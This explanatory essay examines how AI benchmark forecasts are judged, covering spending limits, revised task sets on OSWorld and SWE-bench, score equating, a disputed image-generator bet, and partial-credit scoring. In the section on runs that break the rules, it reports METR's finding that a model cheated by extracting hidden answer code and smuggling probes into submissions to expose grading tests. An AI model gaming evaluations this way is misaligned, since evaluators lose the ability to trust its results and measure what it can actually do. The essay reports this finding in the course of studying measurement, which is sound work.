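An earlier ARC benchmark shows how a spending limit can change the verdict on a forecast. ARC-AGI-1 consists of grid puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. In December 2024 ARC Prize reported that OpenAI's o3 model had scored 75.7% within a spending limit of $10,000, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. The grand prize in ARC Prize's competition required 85%. The results fulfilled a forecast that some AI system would reach 85% at any cost, but not one that included the $10,000 limit.

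The higher score did not win the prize either, because ARC Prize awards its competition prizes to open-source solutions and o3 was a closed commercial model. Competition entries also face tight limits on computing and are tested on a separate set of tasks that few people can access. o3 was tested on the "semi-private" tasks, which ARC Prize sends to companies' servers during testing. For the successor benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) acknowledges that this exposure carries some risk of leakage.

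Published results may exceed the limits in an evaluator's own rules. ARC Prize's current policy caps each run on the semi-private tasks at $10,000, but all twelve of Astra's runs on ARC-AGI-3 cost more, with the cheapest at $17,332. If a forecast required a score "under ARC Prize's testing policy", a strict judge would have to ask whether ARC Prize had waived its cap.

A forecaster can also tie the spending limit to what people would cost, rather than to a fixed sum. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) did this in *AI 2025 Forecasts* for RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. They asked what the best score would be by the end of 2025, where 1.0 is the score of an engineer's reference solution. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already scored about 0.6 by making 128 half-hour attempts at each task, with an automatic scoring function picking the best. That is 64 hours of work per task, compared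 with the eight hours most human experts needed to do well. The result still counted because the attempts cost about $1,300, less than the estimated human cost.

The median expert scored 0.66 in eight hours at an estimated cost of $1,500, so Claude was only $200 cheaper and did slightly worse. The human cost estimates also assume that several people attempt a task and the best result counts. Binksmith and colleagues point out that hiring one highly skilled person might be cheaper, since experts at the 90th percentile scored 1.22 in a single eight-hour attempt. A judge who used that person's fee might set a different cost limit.

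For SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, they allowed only one attempt at each. They excluded o3's reported 71.7% because it was the best of five, reasoning that a working engineer generally cannot see the hidden tests that determine which attempt succeeded. On RE-Bench, they allowed an automatic scorer to choose among Claude's attempts. Several RE-Bench tasks involve making a program faster or reducing a model's error, and an engineer can often measure that and keep the best version. Making many attempts is normal in such work, and the cost rule limits how many a system can make.

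"Human cost" also needs a definition. ARC Prize paid the people who tested its ARC-AGI-3 games about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. It also estimated that electricity equal to the energy their brains used would cost 0.067 cents per game. The first figure is about 19,000 times the second, so a forecast that a machine will play "more cheaply than a person" could come true under the first definition long before it does under the second.

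Human help is harder to quantify, because much of it can happen before the test begins. The Decoder describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on an ARC-AGI-3 game with a harness that people had built by hand for a game they knew, but 0% on an unfamiliar game. Nobody had to help it during either game, so both results would satisfy a forecast that only required it to play "without human assistance". A forecaster who wants to exclude this kind of help could require developers to finish the harness before they see the games.

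## Differences in the task set

A benchmark's tasks can change even when a forecaster specifies the interface, harness and budget. Maintainers keep editing the tasks and grading after others have made forecasts about the benchmark, often with good reason. Stanford HAI (2026), Stanford University's institute for AI research, reports error rates of up to 42% on widely used evaluations.

| Change | Usual effect on scores | Reason |
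|---|---|---|
| Maintainers repair a task that rejected correct answers | up | systems get credit for work they could already do |
| Maintainers remove faulty tasks | up | most systems were failing them |
| Maintainers tighten a grader that accepted bad answers | down | undeserved passes disappear |
| A new version brings new tasks | either way | the new tasks may be easier or harder |
| A tester reports results on a subset | usually up | testers tend to drop tasks that are hard to run |
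| Tasks leak into training data | up | a system can remember the answer |

Leaving out even a few tasks can decide whether a forecast was met. OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, has 369 tasks. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* warns that eight of them, which use Google Drive, may not start properly because of network problems. Most testers therefore leave them out. A system that solves 235 tasks scores 65.1% out of 361 and 63.7% out of 369, so whether it meets a 65% target depends on which total is used.

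Larger omissions make the judgment less certain. In the 2025 survey that Binksmith and colleagues ran for AI Digest, a publisher of AI explainers, respondents forecast the best average score on all seven RE-Bench tasks. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was 1.1 and the question resolved at 1.13, but that score covered only five of the tasks. The average over all seven would have reached 1.1 only if the system had averaged at least about 1.03 on the other two.

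### From OSWorld to OSWorld-Verified

On 3 April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a scenario of AI development through 2027. Two of its footnotes forecast benchmark scores for mid-2025. One forecast that AI agents would score 65% on OSWorld, compared with 38% for Operator, OpenAI's computer-using agent, and 70% for a typical skilled non-expert. In a comment on *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025), one of the scenario's co-authors apologised for not having made clear that "mid-2025" meant the end of August.

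On 28 July 2025, a month before that deadline, XLANG Lab replaced OSWorld with OSWorld-Verified. In both versions, a system receives an instruction and control of a Linux computer, and a script checks the computer's final state. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) reports that about ten people spent two months fixing more than 300 reported problems. Many of the scripts had rejected good work. For example, the instruction for joining two data files didn't specify how to handle their header rows, so the team decided to accept every valid way of joining them. Other tasks had stopped working because websites had changed their layout or begun to block automated visitors.

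These repairs should mostly raise scores, but some changes should lower them. Some instructions became more restrictive, for example by requiring the built-in features of the image editor GIMP. About 8% of OSWorld's tasks are deliberately impossible, and a system passes them by recognising this. XLANG Lab found that it had labelled some tasks impossible when an extension or a second program could do them. Once such a task counts as possible, a system no longer earns a point for giving up on it. Neither version is therefore consistently stricter, and a score on Verified doesn't settle whether a forecast about the original was met.

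It is also unclear how much the tasks changed. XLANG Lab reports that, to keep scores comparable, it mainly edited the scripts and reworded tasks only when necessary. Epoch AI inspected every task and found that the July update affected most of the instructions and that the maintainers later changed another 10%. About 10% of the tasks still had serious errors. A similar share rely on live websites, so their difficulty can change even without edits.

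*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) argues that the two versions are similar enough for either to be used to judge the forecast. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 61.4% on Verified on 29 September 2025, and the essay counts this as meeting the forecast a month late and three points short. Its author says that the new version fixes bugs without changing the benchmark's purpose, that some systems did better on it and others worse, and that skilled people score about 70% on both. The last point is weak because XLANG Lab's human figure comes from its original study, and nobody appears to have tested people on the repaired tasks.

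A reader objected that Verified might be easier than the original, since the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored 35.8% on Verified and 28% on the original. With a similar gap, the best system at the time might have scored only about 55.6% on the original. The author replied that Operator's score had dropped from 38% on the original to 31% on Verified, and the reader withdrew the claim that progress was obviously slower than forecast.

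### Converting a score with one bridging system

Claude 3.7 Sonnet has scores on both versions, so it can serve as a bridging system for estimating what Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 61.4% on Verified, would have scored on the original. There are at least three ways to make this estimate, and each makes a different assumption about the repairs.

1. The repairs add the same number of points to every system's score. Claude 3.7 gained 7.8 points, so Sonnet 4.5 would have scored 61.4 − 7.8 = 53.6% on the original.
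2. The repairs raise every score in the same proportion. Claude 3.7's original score was 28 / 35.8 = 0.782 of its Verified score, which gives Sonnet 4.5 61.4 × 0.782 = 48.0%.
3. The repairs remove the same proportion of every system's failures. Claude 3.7's failures fell from 72% to 64.2%, a factor of 0.892. Sonnet 4.5 failed 38.6% of Verified, so it would have failed 38.6 / 0.892 = 43.3% of the original and scored 56.7%.

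The second assumption would be right if the original contained many tasks that no system could pass. A perfect system would then have scored only 78% on the original. The 72.4% that people scored would correspond to about 92.5% on Verified, so the human baseline would be far too low.

The same calculations with Operator give very different answers.

| What the repairs change equally for all systems | Sonnet 4.5's estimated original score, from Claude 3.7 | The same estimate, from Operator |
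|---|---|---|
| Points | 53.6% | 68.4% |
| Proportion of the score | 48.0% | 75.3% |
| Proportion of failures | 56.7% | 65.3% |

With Claude 3.7 as the bridging system, Sonnet 4.5 misses 65% on every assumption. With Operator, it reaches 65% on every assumption.

Operator's lower score on Verified may have little to do with the repairs. A trader commenting on the Manifold prediction market *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* compared scores at different step limits, which cap how many actions a system may take. On the original, OpenAI reported 32.6% for Operator with 50 steps and 36% with 100. *Checking in on AI-2027* attributes the 38% in AI 2027 to a run with 200 steps. On Verified, Operator scored about 31% with either 50 or 100. At 50 steps the drop is only 1.6 points, and adding that to Sonnet 4.5's score gives 63.0%, which again misses the target. XLANG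 Lab also ran the Verified tests with its own implementation of Operator, so part of the drop may come from a different harness. Claude 3.7's gain is more robust, because the model scored 26 to 28% on the original and 35.6 to 35.8% on Verified at similar step limits.

A single bridging system is not enough to establish which of the three assumptions is right, or whether its gain is typical. Claude 3.7's scores are also far below the target, so using them to convert a score of 61.4% requires a long extrapolation. Adding Operator does not solve the problem, because a straight line through the two systems' scores would give Sonnet 4.5 a score of minus 25% on the original.

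### Test equating

Examination boards face a similar problem whenever they write a new version of an exam. Their solution is test equating, a set of statistical methods for adjusting scores when two versions of a test differ slightly in difficulty. The standard textbook is Kolen and Brennan's *Test Equating, Scaling, and Linking* (2014). In one common method, linear equating, large random groups take each version, and a score x on version X converts to a score y on version Y by

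y = M_Y + (S_Y / S_X)(x − M_X),

where M is the average score on a version and S is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores are spread. A student who is one standard deviation above average on X receives the score that is one standard deviation above average on Y. One bridging system provides no spread, so it can supply only the shift in the average. That is the first of the three assumptions above.

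Exam boards may have thousands of students to compare, while few AI systems have scores on both versions of OSWorld. But another equating design might work with fewer systems. Exam boards often put identical questions in both versions of an exam to measure how much of a difference in scores comes from the students who took each one. Any OSWorld tasks that XLANG Lab didn't change could serve the same purpose. If Claude 3.7 had gained eight points on those tasks too, the gain would have to come from the harness, the step limit or chance.

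Equating also aims for a conversion that gives test takers no reason to prefer one version. Claude 3.7 scored higher on Verified, while Operator scored higher on the original. If this held with the same harness and step limit, no single conversion would be fair to both. Equating is meant for versions built to the same plan, so it can't be used to convert scores from OSWorld 2.0, a separate benchmark with much longer tasks and its own scoring.

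### When the OSWorld forecast came true

The forecast was probably wrong about August. *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* reports that the best score on the original test in mid-July was 45.2%. When Verified came out, the best score on it was CoAct-1's 60.76%. That score is below 65% without any conversion, and a conversion based on Claude 3.7 lowers it further. To call the forecast met on time, a judge would have to rely on the doubtful drop in Operator's score.

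On 3 October, Agent S3, running on GPT-5, scored 70% on Verified. Whether that met the milestone depends on the conversion, since the three assumptions used for Claude 3.7 convert 70% to 62.2%, 54.7% and 66.4%. Under the strictest assumption, meeting the milestone would require 83.1% on Verified. By August 2026 the top score was 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a company's copy of the official rankings. That score meets the milestone under all three assumptions, so the remaining dispute is about how late the forecast came true.

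The forecasters did not discuss this problem when they reviewed their predictions. The text of AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) covers the scenario's other benchmark forecast but does not mention OSWorld, and the individual results are in a linked spreadsheet. The review also estimates how fast progress was relative to the scenario, instead of only marking each forecast right or wrong.

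Eli Lifland had to choose a version of OSWorld for the AI Digest survey, which asked for the best score on the benchmark by the end of 2025. When a trader on Manifold asked whether OSWorld-Verified results should count, he replied that the question should resolve on the original "as best we can estimate". He planned to ask the OSWorld team for an original score and, if they had none, to use his best guess or annul the question.

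The survey resolved at 72.6%, which is almost certainly a Verified score. It matches the result that Simular (2025), the company behind Agent S3, announced on 16 December, months after the new tasks had replaced the old ones. By then, a trader had also concluded that Verified scores counted.

Epoch AI first reported the result as 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6% without giving a reason. The most likely explanation is that 66.3% was the best score by a single model. Traders on Manifold noticed that the leaderboard showed only single models by default. The survey accepted any AI system, including one that runs several attempts and chooses among them without seeing the benchmark's scores. The correction moved the answer to the traders' question from the 60–70% bracket to the 70–80% bracket.

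Lifland's original plan could have moved the answer further. Converting 72.6% through Claude 3.7 gives 56.8% to 69.3%, and converting it through Operator gives 75.4% to 89.0%. The answer could have fallen in any of four brackets, depending on the bridging system and the assumption.

### SWE-bench Verified and its starting score

AI 2027's other benchmark forecast was that mid-2025 agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The tasks stayed the same, but people disagree about which starting score to measure progress from. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 62.3% with one attempt at each problem and 70.3% when it made several attempts in parallel and a scoring model chose among them. The best single-attempt scores on the public leaderboard were around 65%. The AI Futures Project uses a starting point of 72% without naming the system that scored it.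 The closest match is o3's best-of-five score of 71.7%, which the AI Digest survey had excluded.

The choice makes a large difference to how much of the forecast gain seems to have happened by August.

| Starting score | Best later score | Gain achieved | Gain forecast | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62.3%, one attempt | 74.5%, one attempt | 12.2 points | 22.7 points | 54% |
| 70.3%, parallel attempts | 80.2%, parallel attempts | 9.9 points | 14.7 points | 67% |
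| 72%, AI Futures Project | 74.5%, one attempt | 2.5 points | 13 points | 19% |

The first two rows each compare scores measured the same way. The third probably doesn't, if its starting score came from multiple attempts, and it makes progress look about three times slower. The forecast was wrong by every measure, because no score reached 85% by the end of August. But a forecaster who started from 62.3% made a much bolder claim than one who started from 72%.

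A later audit gave reason to doubt that 85% was a sensible target. OpenAI released it on 23 February 2026, and The Decoder covered it in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The audit examined 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. If a correct solution could never pass those tests, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%, which is below the 85% target.

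The true ceiling was somewhat higher, because models could pass some of the flawed problems. Epoch AI found that the models it had tested had together solved 435 of the problems (87%), which must include at least 17 of the flawed ones. A flawed test may accept one correct solution and reject others, and a model trained on the original fix might reproduce the accepted solution. OpenAI's audit found that some of the problems had been in models' training data. So near the ceiling, a higher score may reflect memorized fixes more than better programming.

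It makes more sense to leave the verdict as a miss than to remove the flawed problems and rescore the results. If all the problems that the best August system solved were sound, its score would rise from 74.5% to about 89% on the remaining 418, well above the target. But the same correction would raise the AI Futures Project's starting score from 72% to 86%, so the forecast would already have been true when the scenario came out. Because of the flawed problems, though, the last few points of the shortfall are only weak evidence about what the systems could do.

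### FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very difficult mathematics problems. In May 2026, the best score on the original 50 Tier 4 problems was 48%. In June, Epoch AI published a corrected version with 43 problems (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). In September, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set. The apparent rise is 49.6 percentage points in four months, but some of it may come from the corrections.

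If Epoch AI removed seven of the original 50 problems to leave the 43, and May's best system had failed all seven, its score would rise from 48% (24 out of 50) to 55.8% (24 out of 43) without it solving anything new. This is a rough upper limit on the effect of removing the problems.

Repairs could account for much more of the rise. Epoch AI's update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If the proportion was the same in Tier 4, 21 of the original 50 had errors, and 14 of those stayed in the set after repair. If the errors were the only reason May's system failed those 14, it would have solved 38 of the 43 corrected problems, or 88.4%. On these assumptions, the corrections could explain up to about 40 points of the rise, leaving about nine for better models. If the errors made no difference to May's score, better models would account for the whole rise.

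The range is wide because the calculation includes no system tested on both the original and corrected problems. Running May's best system on the 43 corrected problems would show how much the corrections changed its score. That new score could then be compared fairly with Astra's on identical tasks, provided that the same people ran both tests in the same way. This condition matters because OpenAI's o3 scored about 25% on an earlier version of FrontierMath in OpenAI's own tests but at most 18.7% in Epoch AI's.

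The corrections also affect which forecasts could come true. If all 21 errors had made their problems unsolvable, the highest possible score on the original set would have been 58%. A 2025 forecast that no system would reach 80% on Tier 4 by the end of 2026 would then have been certain to come true on that set, but it was wrong on the corrected one.

### Choosing a version in advance

Binksmith and colleagues planned for changes to Cybench, a benchmark of hacking challenges, by tying their question to the 40 tasks published in August 2024. This keeps the task set the same, including any errors, but the question becomes hard to resolve if everyone moves to a newer version.

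AI Digest's 2026 survey takes the opposite approach in at least two questions. Manifold's *What will be the best GSOBench score by Dec 31, 2026?*, a market that matches the survey's question on making software faster, uses the newest official task set if it has "comparable scope". Manifold's *What will be the best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score by Dec 31, 2026?* also uses the latest version, and resolves as ambiguous if nobody publishes a result in 2026. Somebody is likely to run the newest version, but people have to make their forecasts without knowing how hard it will be.

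Another market on Manifold, about when a system will reach 95% on OSWorld-Verified, resolves as N/A if anyone substantially modifies or discontinues the benchmark. This rule avoids a conversion but doesn't define "substantially". The maintainers had changed another 10% of the instructions within months of releasing Verified, and traders could reasonably disagree about whether a similar change would void the market.

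A forecaster can also combine these rules. The question could name a fixed version and allow a newer one only if, say, five systems have scores on both versions with the same harness and step limit. It would also need to state how to convert scores between the versions, because a judge who picks the formula after seeing the result can influence the verdict.

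## Differences in grading and thresholds

Even if a forecaster specifies the test version and how to convert scores between versions, the verdict still depends on who grades the answers, because graders can disagree about whether the same output passes. The verdict can also change with the number of attempts, the credit given for unfinished work, and the treatment of runs in which a system cheats.

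### A bet on image generators

In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that image generators would soon master compositionality, the ability to combine the parts of a scene as a description requires. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, but if the prompt put the lipstick on the fox, the picture often put it on the astronaut. Alexander expected slightly better models to fix this, while Vitor thought it would take something close to human-level AI.

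Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms of Alexander's bet. On 1 June 2025, the bettors would give five prompts to the best image generator of the time, which Alexander could choose, and generate ten images for each. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one image was "correct in every particular". If the bettors disagreed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would decide.

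Three months later, Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* announced that Google's Imagen had passed three prompts. Imagen refused to draw people, so Alexander had replaced the people in the prompts with robots. Readers objected, and Surge AI, a company whose staff rate the output of AI models, asked ten raters to judge each picture. The company tested newer generators in January 2024, as Chen (2024) describes in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*.

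| Prompt, in brief | Imagen, graded by Alexander | The same pictures, graded by Surge AI | DALL·E 3 images that Surge AI accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stained glass: a raven with a key on a woman's shoulder | fail | fail | 0 of 10 |
| Oil painting: a man looking at a cat in a top hat | pass | pass (9 of 10 raters) | 9 of 10 |
| Digital art: a child on a llama with a bell on its tail | pass | split (5 of 10 raters) | 0 of 10 |
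| 3D render: an astronaut holding a fox in lipstick | fail | fail | 0 of 10 |
| Pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball | pass | fail | 2 of 10 |
| Prompts passed | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Alexander's claim of victory depended on two departures from the terms, the first of which was replacing the people in the prompts with robots. All five original prompts contain a person, so on a literal reading a generator that will not draw people scores zero. The intent of the bet favours Alexander here, because the bet was about whether a generator could put a scene together, and Google's refusal to let Imagen draw people is not evidence about that. But it is hard to tell whether the robots made the test easier or harder. A robot may be easier to draw than a person, because nobody knows exactly what it should look like, while a robot farmer is a more unusual request than a farmer.

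The second departure was lenient grading. Surge AI accepted the robots but still found only one clear pass. The raters were evenly split on the llama, because some saw a globe where Alexander saw a bell. Nobody thought the robot with the basketball looked like a farmer. Alexander had counted it partly because it wore a little hat and partly because of the changed prompt, since he thought asking for a robot had made the farmer harder to draw.

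The terms did not say how to combine several graders' opinions. If all ten raters had to accept a picture, Imagen would have passed no prompts, because one rater rejected even the best cat picture. If half were enough, it would have passed two. No reasonable voting rule gives the three Alexander needed, so the failure of his claim had little to do with how Surge AI counted votes.

Surge AI also showed people some of the pictures without the prompts and asked them to guess the prompts. None of the published guesses for the llama mentioned a bell on the tail. This method prevents graders from seeing what they expect, but it is stricter than the bet because people leave things out when they describe a picture. For example, none of the published guesses for the cat picture mentioned the factory in its prompt, even though the cat was Imagen's one clear success.

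Alexander withdrew his claim. By January 2024, DALL·E 3 was one prompt short of the threshold, and Chen used the same method on its two closest attempts at the astronaut. In one, people saw a fox in lipstick floating near the astronaut, who was not holding it. In the other, the astronaut held the fox, but people took the red at its mouth for a tongue or a cherry.

Other people had forecast that verdict. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) asked whether a generator would win "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction", and resolved as No. Naming a grader makes a question easy to resolve, but forecasters then have to predict how strict the grader will be as well as how good the generators will get. Traders on prediction markets had given Alexander a 62% chance of winning that year, and some of them later insulted Chen.

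The bet ended with little argument. On 1 June 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o passed all five prompts, each on the first attempt, and its images showed people. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won. He accepted the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint, but Alexander would still have won if GPT-4o had failed any two prompts.

Alexander wrote in the settlement post that "we agreed" to let robots stand in for people. Vitor also conceded, but he objected that Alexander had adjusted the terms, claimed victory and retracted the claim without consulting him. Alexander reports this objection in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*, where he accepted the criticism and apologised. The use of robots did not affect the final result, but if Imagen had drawn a convincing robot farmer in 2022, the two men would have had to settle whether one of them could change the prompts without the other's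 agreement.

### Whether the bet measured the wider ability

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the claims made for such systems, thought Alexander had won the bet but concluded too much from it. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, he objected to the idea that GPT-4o had "mastered" compositionality. The five prompts had been public for three years, so a company could have trained its model on them or on pictures made to resemble them. He also wrote new prompts that GPT-4o failed. One asked for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and GPT-4o failed all four attempts.

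Alexander replied that GPT-4o also succeeds on other prompts of about the same difficulty, so training on the original five could not explain its success. Marcus himself reported that it correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten altered two of Marcus's older examples and got good pictures of both, including a horse riding a cowboy. The same commenter got many errors on a prompt about a woman writing with her left hand while wearing a watch that showed 3:20.

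Alexander had already published a failure on one of the harder prompts in the settlement post, which involved a fox, a newspaper, a basketball, a raven and a key. He compared the failure to that of a person trying to keep a long description in mind after hearing it once, though he admitted he could not prove the comparison was right.

Part of the disagreement comes from the pass mark. If every detail in a picture has to be correct, longer prompts are harder even for a system that is equally good at each detail. A generator that gets each detail right 90% of the time, independently, will draw a scene with three details correctly 73% of the time and a scene with ten details only 35% of the time. Failures on scenes with many details therefore show that "mastered" was too strong a word, but not that the success on simpler scenes was memorised. Marcus's examples may also reveal a weakness in counting,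 since several of the errors were in the number of arms, heads or wheels.

Someone could separate memorisation from ability by writing a few dozen new prompts with as many objects and relations as the original five, then comparing the success rates on the two sets. Neither side reported doing this. Marcus instead predicted that counterexamples "will still be easy to find at the end of 2027". This prediction fails the clairvoyance test as a milestone because it sets no limit on how long an easy search can take or how complicated a prompt may be.

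### The effect of repeated attempts

Alexander needed only one correct image out of ten. Suppose a generator gets each image right with probability 0.1. The chance that it passes a prompt is one minus the chance that all ten images are wrong:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

To win the bet it must pass three, four or five of the prompts. With q = 0.65 as the chance of passing each, the probability of that is

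10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵ ≈ 0.77.

With one image per prompt, q is 0.1 and the same formula gives less than 1%. So a generator that gets nine images out of ten wrong would probably meet the bet's conditions under the actual rules, but almost certainly wouldn't if it were allowed only one image per prompt.

These figures assume that the images are independent and that every prompt is equally hard. The second assumption failed badly for DALL·E 3, which got 11 of its 50 images right, or 22%. If every image had a 22% chance of being right regardless of the prompt, DALL·E 3 would have met the bet's terms more than 99% of the time. It failed because nine of the eleven correct images were cats. The independence assumption can also fail, because a generator that always misinterprets a phrase will make the same mistake in all ten attempts, and the extra attempts then add very little.

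Extra attempts also give the grader more chances to accept a bad picture. Suppose a generator never gets a picture right and the grader wrongly accepts 5% of bad pictures. With ten pictures per prompt, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance on each prompt is 40%, and the generator would win the bet 32% of the time, even if the grader is unbiased. Lenient grading that would be harmless with one picture per prompt can therefore decide the result.

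GPT-4o did much better than the bet required. A generator with a 10% success rate would get all five prompts right at the first attempt once in 100,000 tries. But five successes in a row do not show that a generator is reliable, since one that gets 55% of such images right would still get five in a row about 5% of the time. A forecaster who wanted to know when generators would be reliable should have asked for eight or nine correct images out of ten, a standard DALL·E 3 would have met only for the cat.

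### Partial and full credit

Some tests, including the Mathematical Olympiad, give marks for incomplete work. OSWorld 2.0, XLANG Lab's benchmark of long computer tasks, has two scores. The first, which Epoch AI charts, is the percentage of tasks in which an agent passes every checkpoint. The second, the partial score, is the average weighted share of checkpoints it passes. An agent might earn partial credit on an expense claim for the right amount and receipts even if it never submitted the claim.

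XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reported in June that the best agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the 108 tasks. In September OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Someone comparing the two numbers would see a gain of 52 points in under three months.

Most of that gain comes from the change in scoring. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8% in the same run, which accounts for 34 of the 52 points. The other 18 points are not all progress either, because OpenAI used the benchmark's August release, included only the tasks that work without an internet connection, and reported Astra's best score at any level of reasoning effort. OpenAI reported 65.7% for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same tasks and scoring, so the gain between the two models was about seven points.

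The two scores can also rank systems differently. With several actions allowed per step, GPT-5.5 had a higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% to 48.9%) but completed fewer tasks (13.0% to 18.2%). A forecast about which company would lead could therefore be right by one score and wrong by the other.

If all tasks count equally, the share of tasks an agent completes cannot exceed its average partial score, because a completed task contributes 100% to the average and no task contributes less than zero. Astra scored 72.6%, so it completed fewer than 80% of the offline tasks in that run. The score does not establish whether Astra completed a third of them, since in principle it could have done 72.6% of every task and finished none.

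*RSIAgent* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) helps narrow this down by giving both scores for several systems, though not Astra, on the 82 offline tasks.

| System | Partial score | Tasks completed in full |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.13% | 28.10% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.19% | 34.72% |
| Zhu and colleagues' agent, before it explores the software | 71.97% | 37.80% |
| Zhu and colleagues' agent, after exploring | 78.98% | 42.68% |

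A straight line through the results for Sol and Opus 5 would put Astra at about 37% of tasks completed. But Steel.dev, a site that tracks results for AI agents, lists an agent from the company Simular with a partial score of 73.0% and 28.25% of tasks completed, both reported by Simular. That agent may have faced a different set of tasks. If it faced the same set, a partial score near Astra's can correspond to a completion rate anywhere from 28% to 38%. Astra's result alone would then not show whether a forecast that some system would complete a third of the tasks had been met, though Opus 5 would already have met it with 34.72%.

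The relation between the partial score and the share of tasks completed is also far from constant. OSWorld 2.0 has about 27 checkpoints per task. If an agent passed each of 27 equally weighted checkpoints independently with probability 0.95, its partial score would be 95%, but it would complete only 25% of the tasks. With probability 0.98, it would complete 58%. Real agents complete more tasks at a given partial score than this model predicts, because their successes are concentrated in the tasks they are good at. Still, a forecaster who extends a trend in one score should not expect the other to follow it.

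Even two partial scores may come from different graders. On average, 11.5% of the credit in OSWorld 2.0 depends on a language model's judgment, for example of whether an email suits its context. XLANG Lab used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for this. Steel.dev lists a partial score of 77.9% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, graded by Opus 4.8 on modified tasks. That is five points above Astra's score, but the difference is not a sound basis for resolving a question about which model leads.

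### Runs that break the rules

A system can also produce a correct answer by a method that the test forbids. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same kind of harness (METR, 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it.

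METR calculated the time horizon in three ways. An invented example shows why the results differ so much. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, with two honest successes, two honest failures and six runs in which it reaches the right answer by cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the example | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 2 of 10 | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
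| Discard the run | 2 of 4 | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | 8 of 10 | over 270 hours | outside the reliable range |

The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to half, so this task would be beyond the model's horizon under the first rule, exactly at it under the second, and well within it under the third.

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for measuring what work the model can be trusted to do. It may understate ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success measures something else, since a model that finds the answer key has not shown that it can write the program. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval runs from half a day to more than a year.

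The choice also affects comparisons between models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The higher estimates would probably put GPT-5.6 Sol first.

A forecast might have said that some model would reach a time horizon of 24 hours on METR's tests by the end of June 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet that milestone under METR's standard method, which has the advantage that METR adopted it before anyone saw this result. But the interval for that estimate includes 24 hours, and METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. If the forecast required a reliable estimate, GPT-5.6 Sol's result does not settle whether the milestone was met. METR also believes that prompts and the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another tester might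 have obtained runs with less cheating and a usable figure from the same model.

### The humans who set the pass mark

Many milestones use human performance as the pass mark, so the result can depend on which humans take the test. AI Impacts' 2016 survey asked when a system would match a typical human at transcribing people with different accents against background noise. A laboratory might instead compare its system with professional transcribers, because they are easy to hire and their work sets the commercial standard.

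Suppose that on a set of noisy recordings, typical listeners get 12% of the words wrong, professionals get 6% wrong, and the system gets 9% wrong. The system has met the survey's milestone by beating typical listeners, although the laboratory, which compares it with professionals, would report that it lost to humans. If the system beat the professionals on those recordings, it would also have met the milestone, because the professionals did better than typical listeners. A win over professionals on clear telephone calls would not be enough evidence, since the system might cope worse with noise than people do. Professionals also aren't always better than typical listeners. For example, someone from Glasgow may follow a strong Glaswegian accent more easily than a trained transcriber from Texas.

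"Typical" is ambiguous as well. If nine out of ten listeners get 8% of the words wrong and the tenth, who barely knows the language, gets 60% wrong, their mean error rate is 13.2% and their median is 8%. A system with a 10% error rate would beat the mean but not the median. The survey's wording also leaves open whether people may replay the recording, which would help them most when the noise is bad.

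### Scores close to the pass mark

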